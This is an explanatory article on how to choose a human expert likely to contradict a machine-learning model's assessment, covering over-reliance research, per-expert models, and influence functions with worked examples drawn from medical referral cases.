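# Choosing a human expert to give a second opinion on an algorithm's assessment

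## Why ask a second expert about an algorithm's assessment

People in hospitals, courts, public services and personnel departments increasingly see an algorithm's assessment when they make decisions. The algorithm is usually a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from past cases. Those cases often include human experts' judgements, such as diagnoses made by a group of doctors. The decision-maker is the person who sees the model's assessment and makes the final decision. A second opinion is a further human judgement on a case that an algorithm, and perhaps one person, has already assessed.

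Doctors use photographs of the back of the eye to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness if it isn't treated early. They grade each photograph from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a grade of 3 or more means that the patient should see a specialist. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, worked with a large collection of these photographs, each typically graded by one to three doctors. On more than 20% of the images, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient should see a specialist.

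Suppose a hospital trains a model on grades like these, and the model labels a new patient's photograph "refer". The physician in charge sees nothing in the photograph that would justify a referral, and the model's output includes no reasons. The doctors who graded the training photographs might well have disagreed about this one, but the label doesn't show that. She can follow the label, overrule it or ask a colleague, and if she asks, she has to choose which colleague.

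Doubt of this kind is common in practice. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. In most cases, the AI tool's result differed from the radiologist's first view, and the tool gave no explanation. The lung specialists went back to the scan and worked through the differences, while the breast specialists, who had under three minutes a case, mostly dismissed the tool's result. "How can you trust the machine that much?" asked one doctor, who would have to answer for the diagnosis. The lung and breast tools had learned from long-term radiological outcomes. When a model learns from doctors' own readings instead, some of those doctors may share the physician's doubt.

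### How a model learns from several experts

Supervised learning means fitting a model to examples for which somebody has already supplied the answer. The notation follows *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022), which proposed a way to recommend an expert likely to contradict the algorithm. A case *x* might be a photograph or a list of measurements from it. The experts are *h*₁ to *h*ₖ, and expert *h*ᵢ's judgement of the case is *d*ᵢ(*x*), which equals 1 for yes ("refer") and 0 for no. The experts need not all have judged the same cases, and one judgement per case is enough.

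A pooled model learns from all these judgements without distinguishing who made them. For a new case, it predicts the probability, *f*(*x*), that an expert's judgement would be 1. The model's prediction, *d̂*(*x*) (read "d-hat"), is 1 if *f*(*x*) reaches a threshold, *τ* (tau), and 0 otherwise. People choose the threshold, and a hospital that is more concerned about missed referrals than needless ones will set it low.

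Pooling doctors' grades hides whether the doctors disagree with one another or are each inconsistent. Suppose five doctors have each graded the same number of similar-looking photographs, and three always refer such patients while two never do. The pooled model gives a probability of 0.6. It also gives 0.6 if each of the five refers such patients three times out of five, varying from day to day. With *τ* at 0.5, the label is "refer" both times. In the first group, a physician who wants to hear the argument against referral can ask either of two colleagues, whose names are in the training data, but in the second group no colleague is more likely than the others to oppose referral.

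Disagreement probably reflects both lasting differences between experts and each expert's own inconsistency. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20%. If that is typical, a good part of the apparent difference between experts is inconsistency within each expert, which no method can predict from who the expert is.

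### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A physician who doubts an algorithm's assessment may follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, found that researchers count these errors in different ways. The older method compares the advice only with the final decision, so a doctor who follows wrong advice counts as over-relying even if they would have made the same mistake alone. A newer method records the doctor's own answer first, then looks at what happens when that answer and the advice conflict.

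By the newer method, the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* relied on the AI far too little. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. Over-reliance is harder to isolate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. The gap could reflect over-reliance, but the cases where the AI fails may also be harder for people. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* gives a clearer count. AI assistance led inexperienced doctors to correct their initial diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%.

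An expert chosen because she will contradict the algorithm may stop the decision-maker from following a wrong assessment. But when the assessment is right, her opinion can only make the decision-maker more likely to reject it.

### Why explanations and displayed uncertainty seemed insufficient

Designers first tried to help decision-makers who doubted a prediction by showing them more output from the model. This could be an explanation, which might highlight the words or features that counted most towards the prediction, or a measure of the model's uncertainty, usually a confidence score. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged that neither was enough, and the evidence at the time supported this view.

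In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave 1,626 people three tasks and an AI about as accurate as they were, so that each side had a fair chance of catching the other's mistakes. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve performance significantly more than simply showing the AI's confidence, and they made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

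A plausible reason is that these aids often give people little information they didn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments and found that explanations helped people spot deceptive writing but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, where they added almost no new information. Confidence scores have a similar limit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment where people followed high-confidence advice more readily but decided no better, because the cases on which the AI was unsure were hard for them too. A physician who learns that the model is only 55% sure still has the same photograph and the same training, and she may only become less confident in her decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a display of forecast uncertainty lowered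 participants' confidence in their decisions, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did.

Later research is more favorable to explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis according to whether participants were told afterwards if they had been right. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did an estimated 0.3 standard deviations better, though that estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, finds that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings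 are correlational, but they suggest that explanations can help people who can check them against results. The breast radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study could not fully do this, because they lacked complete feedback on patients' later health.

A colleague can give another trained reading of the case and answer questions about it, which the model's output may not do. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that improved reliance. They list showing uncertainty and two common kinds of explanation among the measures that had no effect. However, their entry for second opinions is based on two papers, and 20 of the 22 papers in the review tested novices.

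### Uncertainty, disagreement and error

Before the physician asks anyone, she needs to know what a colleague's disagreement would mean. It is easy to run together four different conditions:

- The model is uncertain: *f*(*x*) lies close to one half.
- The experts disagree with one another: at least two of them give different judgements on *x*.
- A particular expert disagrees with the model: for one named expert *h*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ(*x*) differs from *d̂*(*x*).
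- The model is wrong: *d̂*(*x*) differs from the correct answer.

Each can occur without the other three. In the invented example below, *τ* is 0.5 and there are three doctors, of whom Dr A is the one the physician is considering asking.

| Photograph | *f*(*x*) | Model | Dr A | Dr B | Dr C | Correct answer | The only condition present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | refer | refer | refer | refer | refer | The model is uncertain |
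| 2 | 0.95 | refer | refer | refer | don't refer | refer | The experts disagree with one another |
| 3 | 0.95 | refer | don't refer | don't refer | don't refer | refer | Dr A disagrees with the model |
| 4 | 0.95 | refer | refer | refer | refer | don't refer | The model is wrong |

The seemingly odd case of Photograph 3 could arise if the doctors had read the patient's notes, which the model lacks, and been misled by them. Photograph 2 shows why it matters to name the expert. When the answer is yes or no and the experts disagree, at least one of them must contradict the model. But a physician who knows only that they disagree may still ask Dr A, who will give her the same answer as the model.

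In real data too, people can disagree about cases that algorithms get right, and they can do so without being unsure. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image-recognition models with the people who had labelled the same images. In a set of 10,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, people disagreed about 5,044 pictures on which all eight models agreed, and the models were wrong on 8 of those. In a set of 3,572 faces, where the task was to name the emotion, people disagreed about 1,195 faces on which the models agreed, and the models were wrong on 103. Errors were far more frequent when the models disagreed as well, with most of the models wrong on 497 of 1,376 faces. The comparison puts dissenters at a disadvantage because the majority vote counted as the correct answer. About fifty people also labelled each animal or vehicle, so a single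 slip was enough to count as disagreement. Still, disagreement among people was a poor guide to error when the models were unanimous. It also doesn't imply that anyone was hesitating. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), people who judged whether a statement followed from a text or a picture stayed fairly confident even on items that divided them.

A model's own uncertainty cannot stand in for disagreement among the experts, because doctors usually know things about a patient that are not in the photograph. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but one has a medical history that leads every doctor to refer and the other has a history that leads every doctor not to. A model given only the photograph would estimate a 0.5 probability of referral for both. Disagreement can be measured as the chance that two randomly drawn judgements differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared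 shares. Calculated from the model's output, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 for each patient, but among the doctors it is zero. Raghu and colleagues proved that this calculation overstates the doctors' disagreement on average when a model has less information than they do.

Singh and Pakrashi's models made the opposite error, giving confident predictions on images that people disagreed about. The models were trained on a single label per image, which doesn't show whether anyone disagreed.

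### Whether to ask, whom to ask and who decides

Asking for a second opinion involves three separate choices. One is whether to ask, which depends on the case. Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict doctors' disagreement directly from the photograph. Given one photograph with high disagreement and one with low, the model's score ranked them correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best score they derived from an ordinary classifier. The advantage is modest, and a physician can use a high score to decide to consult someone, but not to choose whom.

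De-Arteaga and colleagues focus on whom to ask for a second opinion. They look for an expert whose judgement would differ from *d̂*(*x*), and they allow for there being no such expert, so their method is also relevant to whether to ask at all. In their proposal, the second opinion is advice and the decision-maker keeps the final say, but an organisation could equally let the second expert decide.

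The argument for recommending a dissenting expert has four premises. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested only the first in their experiment and left studies with human decision-makers to future work.

1. Past data reveal how the experts differ. If most disagreement comes from experts who waver, like the second group of five doctors, the data contain no stable differences to recover.
2. A predicted disagreement is a sign that the algorithm may be wrong. A predicted disagreement is a forecast, made before anybody asks her, that a given expert would contradict the algorithm on the case. The forecast could be perfectly accurate and still say nothing about error, if the experts who dissent are usually mistaken.
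3. The expert who disagrees is the right one to ask. She may dissent because she knows this kind of case unusually well, or because she is unusually bad at it, and a colleague who would side with the algorithm may be the better judge.
4. The decision-maker will use the answer well, which means changing course when the dissenter is right and holding firm when she is not.

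## Predicting how each expert would judge a case

The most direct way to find an expert who would contradict the algorithm is to predict each expert's answer and compare it with the algorithm's label. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this the naive approach. It trains a separate model for each expert, using only the cases that expert judged. For a new case *x*, each model gives the probability, *f*ᵢ(*x*), that its expert *h*ᵢ would answer yes.

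### Two selection rules

If the algorithm's label is "refer", the physician asks the doctor with the lowest probability of referring the patient. If the label is "don't refer", she asks the doctor with the highest. In symbols, the expert to ask is

- arg minᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) when *d̂*(*x*) = 1
- arg maxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) when *d̂*(*x*) = 0

where "arg min" means the expert with the smallest value and "arg max" the expert with the largest.

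Suppose doctors A, B and C have each graded ten photographs much like the new one. Doctor A referred nine of the patients, B seven and C two, so their predicted probabilities of referring the new patient are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. A pooled model would give 18 out of 30, or 0.6, which is above a *τ* of 0.5, so the label is "refer". The physician asks C, who has an estimated 80% chance of disagreeing with that label.

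This rule always selects a doctor, even when none is likely to disagree with the algorithm. If the three doctors had referred 95, 93 and 92 out of 100 such patients, the physician would ask the third, who would probably confirm the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore give a second version, which considers only doctors whose probability falls on the other side of *τ* from the algorithm's label. C still qualifies in the first example, but in the second no doctor is below 0.5, so the method selects nobody.

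Reusing the algorithm's own threshold makes the required chance of disagreement depend on the algorithm's label. Suppose a hospital sets *τ* at 0.2. When the label is "refer", a doctor qualifies only if she is more than 80% likely to disagree. When the label is "don't refer", a doctor with a 0.25 probability of referring qualifies, although she is 75% likely to agree with the algorithm. A separate cut-off for the chance of disagreement would avoid this.

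### Enough cases and calibrated probabilities

In a test by De-Arteaga and colleagues, independent models found a dissenter less often than the influence method did. The researchers recommend independent models only where each expert has judged enough cases. Ten cases are certainly too few. If C referred 2 patients out of 10 and B referred 7, the 95% confidence interval for the true referral rate would run from about 6% to 51% for C and from about 40% to 89% for B. If they referred the same shares of 100 patients, the intervals would narrow to 13–29% and 60–78% and no longer overlap.

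Picking the most extreme doctor makes the problem worse, because the lowest of many estimates is often low by luck. If twenty doctors would each refer 70% of a certain kind of patient, and each has seen ten such patients, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them referred four or fewer. The threshold version would then recommend a doctor as a likely dissenter even though she is no different from her colleagues.

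The probabilities also need to be calibrated, meaning that a doctor refers about 30% of the cases to which that doctor's model gives 0.3. The selection rule compares numbers from separate models, so an error in one can change who gets the request. Suppose A's model gives 0.3 for patients whom A refers half the time, while B's model correctly gives 0.35. The physician will ask A, although B is more likely to disagree.

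Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that predicts a doctor's overall referral rate for every photograph is well calibrated but does not use the photograph. If all the models were like that, the physician would ask the same doctor every time the label was "refer", the one who refers the fewest patients overall.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that if any calibrated model gives a set of cases a 95% probability of some decision, experts make that decision in about 95% of them. But a probability near one half doesn't show that experts are inconsistent, because a better model might have predicted their decisions well. By the same reasoning, a physician has much better grounds for expecting dissent from a doctor whose predicted probability of referring is 0.05 than from one at 0.45.

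### When experts see different patients

Hospitals seldom assign patients to doctors at random. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues note that experienced physicians are likely to see more severe cases than junior ones, and that staff who answer a child-abuse hotline at night or on weekends may get different calls from their colleagues. This can make experts look different when they are not, or alike when they differ. Both happen in this invented example:

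| Doctor | Share of her patients who are severe cases | Refers severe cases | Refers mild cases | Refers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day doctor | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Night doctor | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Senior doctor | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |

The day and night doctors would treat any given patient alike, and the senior doctor is the one likely to oppose a referral, even though the overall rates make the night doctor look unusual. Independent models can capture this if the photograph shows severity, because each model can then estimate separate rates for severe and mild cases. If severity appears only in the patient's notes, differences between patients will appear in the models as differences between doctors. And if the senior doctor has never seen a mild case, her model can only extrapolate from severe ones.

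*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) sets out conditions for comparing judges fairly when each case has only one judge. The first is eligibility, which means that every judge in the comparison must have had some chance of receiving a case, given its recorded facts. The second is unconfoundedness, which means that among cases with the same recorded facts, which judge received a case is unrelated to how the judges would decide it. Random assignment within a court doesn't guarantee eligibility, because two judges who served in different years could never have received the same case.

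They applied this to US asylum applications filed between 2007 and 2014. For each of 92,218 cases, they compared the assigned judge with a colleague hearing cases the same day, and adjusted for factors such as the applicant's nationality and language. In New York, seven of the twenty busiest judges had granted asylum at rates at least 22 percentage points from the court's average. After the adjustment, only one of the seven looked less unusual, so the raw rates had mostly identified judges who did differ from their colleagues.

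The raw rates were more misleading about how often judges would agree. Using only each court's overall grant rate and treating decisions as independent gives an estimate that two judges would agree on 67.5% of cases across the 16 largest courts. Adjusting for recorded facts raises this to 73%. Auerbach and Sobel prefer 78.2%, which assumes that unrecorded facts, such as the strength of the applicant's evidence, increase agreement as much as the recorded facts do. The data cannot confirm that assumption. If neither that assumption nor independence is made, the figure could be anywhere from 62.7% to 88.4%.

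The range is wide because no case was decided by two experts, so the data don't show how often they would agree. Two judges who each grant half of all applications might agree always, never or half the time. A physician looking for someone to contradict the algorithm doesn't need this information. The algorithm's label is already fixed, so the chance that a doctor will contradict it depends only on that doctor's own probability of giving each label. The physician would need the missing information to find someone likely to differ from another doctor, or from herself.

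### Predicting disagreement without predicting anyone's answer

A physician who only wants to know whether to consult someone may not need a model of each colleague. Raghu et al. had already addressed this question with a method called Direct Uncertainty Prediction. Each photograph used to train its disagreement score needs at least two grades, but the graders don't have to be identified. Independent models can be trained with one grade per photograph, as long as the grader is known.

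The usual approach had been to train a classifier to predict how doctors' grades would be distributed and then calculate disagreement from its output. Raghu and colleagues instead calculated a disagreement score for each training photograph from its actual grades, and trained a model to predict that score. The order of these steps explains why the classifier overstates disagreement. Let *o* be everything the doctors know about a patient, *p*(*o*) the probabilities of the different grades given that knowledge, and *U* the resulting chance that two grades differ. With unlimited data, the two approaches would give:

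- directly: E[*U*(*p*(*o*)) | *x*], the average disagreement over patients with this photograph
- through a classifier: *U*(E[*p*(*o*) | *x*]), the disagreement calculated from those patients' averaged probabilities

*U* is concave, so mixing two sets of probabilities gives at least as much disagreement as the two had on average. The classifier's score is therefore too high whenever patients with the same photograph would get different grades. The excess equals the variance of each grade's probability among those patients, summed over the grades. For the two patients with identical photographs but opposite medical histories, the variance is 0.25 for "refer" and 0.25 for "don't refer", which add up to the classifier's entire score of 0.5.

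If the excess were the same for every photograph, it wouldn't affect which ones looked most contentious. Raghu and colleagues built an example in which the excess varies so much that the classifier's score is useless. A number is drawn from one of two bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, and labellers are shown the number and say which curve it came from. The classifier is given only the number's distance from zero. Because the curves mirror each other, it predicts even odds every time, and its disagreement score never changes. But labellers would be evenly split on a number at zero, while at a distance of 3 two of them would disagree only about 0.5% of the time. A model trained directly on disagreement can learn this pattern from the same distance.

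The gains were smaller on the photographs of patients' eyes. Raghu and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest. When they measured disagreement by the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences, the direct score ranked a high-disagreement photograph above a low-disagreement one 74.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the classifier.

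Raghu and colleagues also had a smaller set of photographs, each typically with more than ten individual grades and a final grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. In predicting when the majority of individual grades would differ from the agreed grade, the best direct model scored 81.0% on the same kind of measure and the best classifier scored 79.0%. They then ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades were from the agreed one. The direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.682 with this ranking, compared with 0.660 for the classifier's. Rankings based on a sample of doctors' grades reached 0.641 with four doctors and 0.676 with five, so the direct model's improvement over the classifier was smaller than the gain from adding a fifth doctor.

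Neither of these methods models individual doctors. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compared predicting disagreement directly with methods that model each person. The annotators had read arguments and marked which human values lay behind them, such as achievement or personal security. The researchers trained a separate model for each of four annotators and flagged an argument when the models' predictions differed. They measured success by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the divisive arguments with fewer false alarms. The separate models scored 0.36, and a model that predicted disagreement directly, built on the same language model, scored 0.70.

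The gap probably exaggerates the weakness of individual models. Homayounirad and colleagues added paraphrased examples to balance the data for the direct method but could not do so for the individual models, and random guessing scored 0.51. Still, individual models could plausibly miss disagreements, because their predictions will seldom differ if each one leans towards the more common answer. A hospital could use a direct score to decide when to ask for a second opinion, and use individual models only to choose whom to ask.

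### Sharing data between experts

Researchers who predict individual people's answers have largely moved away from building a separate model for each person. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviewed more than 110 works, mainly on language, and found that the most successful use partial pooling. A partially pooled model applies most of what it learns to all the experts and keeps a smaller part specific to each one.

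One way to predict each expert's judgment is to train a single network on everyone's cases, with a separate final layer for each expert. The shared part learns which features of a photograph matter, and each final layer learns how one doctor turns those features into a grade. Another way is to represent each person by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which the network combines with the case. Embeddings need less data per person, and Xu and Jurgens report that they can cover thousands of annotators who have each labelled few items. A third option, which *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes, is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. This requires annotators to have labelled some of the same items, so it would not work in a hospital where only one doctor assesses each case.

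Medical imaging has developed similarly. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) traces the field from methods that estimated each expert's characteristic errors, to networks with a shared core and a separate component for each expert, to recent systems that take a prompt indicating whose style to imitate. These systems predict how a given expert would outline a structure in an image, which is a more detailed judgement than yes or no.

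How well an individual's judgements can be predicted seems to depend heavily on the data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report a competition in which teams predicted the labels that named annotators had given. In one dataset, 506 people had judged whether social media replies were ironic, averaging about 186 judgements each. Always guessing the most frequent label was wrong 31.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the winning system. No other team did significantly better than this baseline.

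The results were much better on a set of 500 pairs of texts, where the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. The same four people had labelled every pair, saying whether one text followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. It may have helped that there were so few annotators and that they labelled the same cases, but the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which a hospital would not have from a doctor it has not yet asked.

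Large language models can make these predictions without being trained for each person. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, put ten examples of an annotator's past labels into the model's prompt and asked it to predict the next one. They came second overall in the competition, but their 30.0% error rate on the irony data was not significantly better than the guess. The winning team also used past labels and found that they helped far more than facts such as an annotator's age or gender, which made almost no difference.

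Sharing data cannot remove each person's own inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. Predicting new colleagues' judgments is also difficult. According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025), systems that imitate individual experts' outlines typically have a fixed list of experts built in. Xu and Jurgens consider partial pooling better suited to new annotators, but the competition did not test this because everyone in its test data also appeared in the training data.

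## Measuring one expert's influence on a prediction

The second method that De-Arteaga and colleagues propose uses the pooled model to learn how the doctors differ, so it needs no separate model for each expert. Each doctor's past judgements helped shape the pooled model, and the method estimates how the prediction for a new patient would change if one doctor's judgements counted for slightly more. If extra weight on her judgements would lower the predicted probability of a referral, she has probably referred fewer patients like this one than her colleagues have. The physician might then ask her for the case against a "refer" label.

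### Influence functions

The calculation comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a result depends on a few observations or on slightly wrong assumptions. An influence function measures how fast a result changes as one observation gains a little weight. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work by Jaeckel and Hampel in the early 1970s.

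A more obvious way to see how much an observation matters is to delete it and refit the model. In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) objected that deletion treats an observation as either exactly as the model assumes or worthless. An analyst may only suspect that an observation is somewhat less reliable than the rest. Two observations can also have the same effect when deleted but very different effects when their weights change slightly, so Cook studied small changes in weight.

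De-Arteaga and colleagues use Cook's small changes in weight, but measure their effect on a prediction. Cook measured how much worse the refitted model would fit the original data. That loss is smallest at the original weights, where its slope is zero, so he had to measure its curvature. A prediction has no such minimum there, and its slope shows how strongly and in which direction a doctor's judgements affect it.

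In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang used the technique to trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its training cases. In one test, they trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They had removed 20 children from the data so that three of the four who remained were readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. When they calculated every training patient's influence on one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's parameters had not exposed the problem.

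Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a large group, such as all the patients from one hospital. The cases one expert has judged are such a group.

### Deriving an expert's influence

The derivation below follows De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, who adapted Koh and Liang's argument from single cases to experts.

Training case *j* has features *x*ⱼ and a recorded judgement *y*ⱼ, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model has parameters *θ* (theta), a list of numbers that training adjusts, and its prediction *f*(*x*) depends on them. The loss *L*(*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ, *θ*) measures how badly the model fits case *j*, and *R*(*θ*) is the total loss over all the training cases. Training finds the parameters *θ̂* that make *R* as small as possible. At that point no small change in the parameters reduces the total loss, so its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter,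 is zero:

- ∇*R*(*θ̂*) = 0

Now give every case that expert *h*ᵢ judged a weight of 1 + *ε* (epsilon), where *ε* is a very small number, and leave the other weights at 1. Let *S*ᵢ(*θ*) be the total loss on her cases alone. Training would then minimise *R*(*θ*) + *ε* *S*ᵢ(*θ*), and the best parameters would move slightly, from *θ̂* to *θ̂* + *Δ* (delta). The gradient must be zero at the new minimum as well:

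- ∇*R*(*θ̂* + *Δ*) + *ε* ∇*S*ᵢ(*θ̂* + *Δ*) = 0

Because *Δ* is small, a Taylor expansion can replace each gradient at the new parameters with its value at the old ones plus a correction proportional to *Δ*:

- ∇*R*(*θ̂*) + *H* *Δ* + *ε* *g*ᵢ + *ε* ∇²*S*ᵢ(*θ̂*) *Δ* ≈ 0

Here *g*ᵢ = ∇*S*ᵢ(*θ̂*) is the sum of the loss gradients on the expert's cases. *H* is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from *θ̂*. The first term is zero because *θ̂* was already the minimum. The last term multiplies two very small quantities, *ε* and *Δ*, so the derivation drops it. Solving what remains gives the movement of the parameters:

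- *Δ* ≈ −*ε* *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

The last step converts this into a change in the prediction. Let ∇*f*(*x*) be the gradient of the prediction for the new case, which lists how much *f*(*x*) would change with each parameter. Multiplying each entry by the movement of its parameter and adding up the results gives the change in the prediction. (The symbol ᵀ in the formula stands for this operation.) Dividing by *ε* gives the rate of change, which is the influence of expert *h*ᵢ on the prediction for *x*:

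- *I*ᵢ(*x*) = −∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

The rightmost term, *g*ᵢ, shows how the model misfits this expert's judgements. The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, converts that misfit into a change in the parameters, which is smaller for parameters that the other training data constrain tightly. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) converts that change into its effect on the prediction for this patient. The minus sign is needed because *g*ᵢ points towards higher loss and training moves the parameters the other way.

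### The selection rule, with three doctors

When the label is "refer", the physician asks the doctor whose influence would lower the probability of referral the most. When it is "don't refer", she asks the one whose influence would raise it the most:

- arg minᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*) when *d̂*(*x*) = 1
- arg maxᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*) when *d̂*(*x*) = 0

To illustrate the rule, consider doctors A, B and C, who each had ten similar patients and referred nine, seven and two of them, respectively. The example is invented, and its arithmetic does not come from De-Arteaga and colleagues' papers. Suppose the pooled model has one parameter, the referral rate for this kind of patient. Its best value is 18 out of 30, so *f*(*x*) = *θ̂* = 0.6, and ∇*f*(*x*) is 1 because the prediction is the parameter itself.

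The usual loss for a yes-or-no judgement is −log *θ* if the doctor referred the patient and −log(1 − *θ*) if she did not. At *θ̂* = 0.6, the gradient is −1.67 for each referral and +2.5 for each patient not referred, and the Hessian is 125. Doctor A's gradients add up to 9 × (−1.67) + 2.5 = −12.5, so her influence is 12.5 ÷ 125 = 0.1.

| Doctor | Referred | Sum of loss gradients | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
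| A | 9 of 10 | −12.5 | +0.100 |
| B | 7 of 10 | −4.2 | +0.033 |
| C | 2 of 10 | +16.7 | −0.133 |

The label is "refer", so the physician asks C. Independent models led to the same choice. For a model this simple, there is also a shortcut. If expert *h*ᵢ judged *n*ᵢ of the *N* cases of this kind and said yes to a share *r*ᵢ of them, then

- *I*ᵢ(*x*) = (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × (*r*ᵢ − *f*(*x*))

which is her share of the cases times the gap between her own rate and the pooled rate. For C, this is ⅓ × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.133.

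De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a decision-maker could also ask the expert whose influence most favours the model's label, here Doctor A. A physician who cannot see why the model recommends a referral could ask A for the reasons in favour and C for the reasons against.

An expert's influence is the sum of the influences of the cases she judged, so a hospital could also look up which of C's past photographs contributed most. In a simulation with two labellers, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses case-level scores to identify which of one labeller's examples most help or harm the model's ability to predict the other's preferences.

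Influence describes the effect of a very small change in weight, so it is less accurate for large changes. Removing C altogether means setting *ε* to −1. The formula then predicts a rise from 0.6 to 0.733, but refitting the model to A's and B's cases gives 16 out of 20, or 0.8. Koh and colleagues tested influence on five real datasets by removing groups that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training cases. Influence mostly understated the effect of removing a group, as it does for C, but it ranked the groups well (rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99), and choosing whom to ask requires only a good ranking. They also constructed artificial data on which the ranking failed, so a good ranking is not guaranteed.

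### Why somebody always seems to disagree

The three influences in the table add up to zero, as influences always do when training minimises the total loss without an added penalty. Every training case belongs to one expert, so the experts' gradients *g*ᵢ add up to the gradient of the total loss, which is zero at the minimum. The influences therefore add up to −∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ × 0 = 0 for any new case. Equivalently, giving every expert 1% more weight makes the total loss 1% larger everywhere, which doesn't move its minimum.

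Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) state this property for individual observations in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not present the version for experts, but it follows in a few steps from the influence formula and matters for how a hospital could use their method. Unless every expert's influence is exactly zero, at least one expert's must be positive and at least one other's negative.

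The doctors in the earlier example referred 95, 93 and 92 of their 100 similar patients. The pooled rate is 0.933, and their influences are +0.0056, −0.0011 and −0.0044. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a version of their rule that considers only experts whose influence is opposed to the label, and say it may select nobody if nobody is likely to differ. Here it would select the third doctor, even though she refers 92% of such patients. With an unpenalised model, some doctor nearly always refers less often than the pooled model predicts and so has a negative influence, but this does not show that she would decline to refer this patient.

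De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a hospital could require an influence of some minimum size, but they don't say how to set it. One reason for a minimum is to exclude differences that could easily be due to chance. Broderick and colleagues show that the square root of the sum of the squared influences of individual observations estimates the standard error of the result. The same influences can be used to estimate how much influence a doctor would have by chance. Shuffling the names of A, B and C at random among their thirty photographs would give each doctor an average influence of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.043. C's influence of −0.133 is about three standard deviations below zero. For the three doctors with nearly equal rates, the standard deviation is 0.007, so the third doctor's influence of −0.0044 could easily be due to chance.

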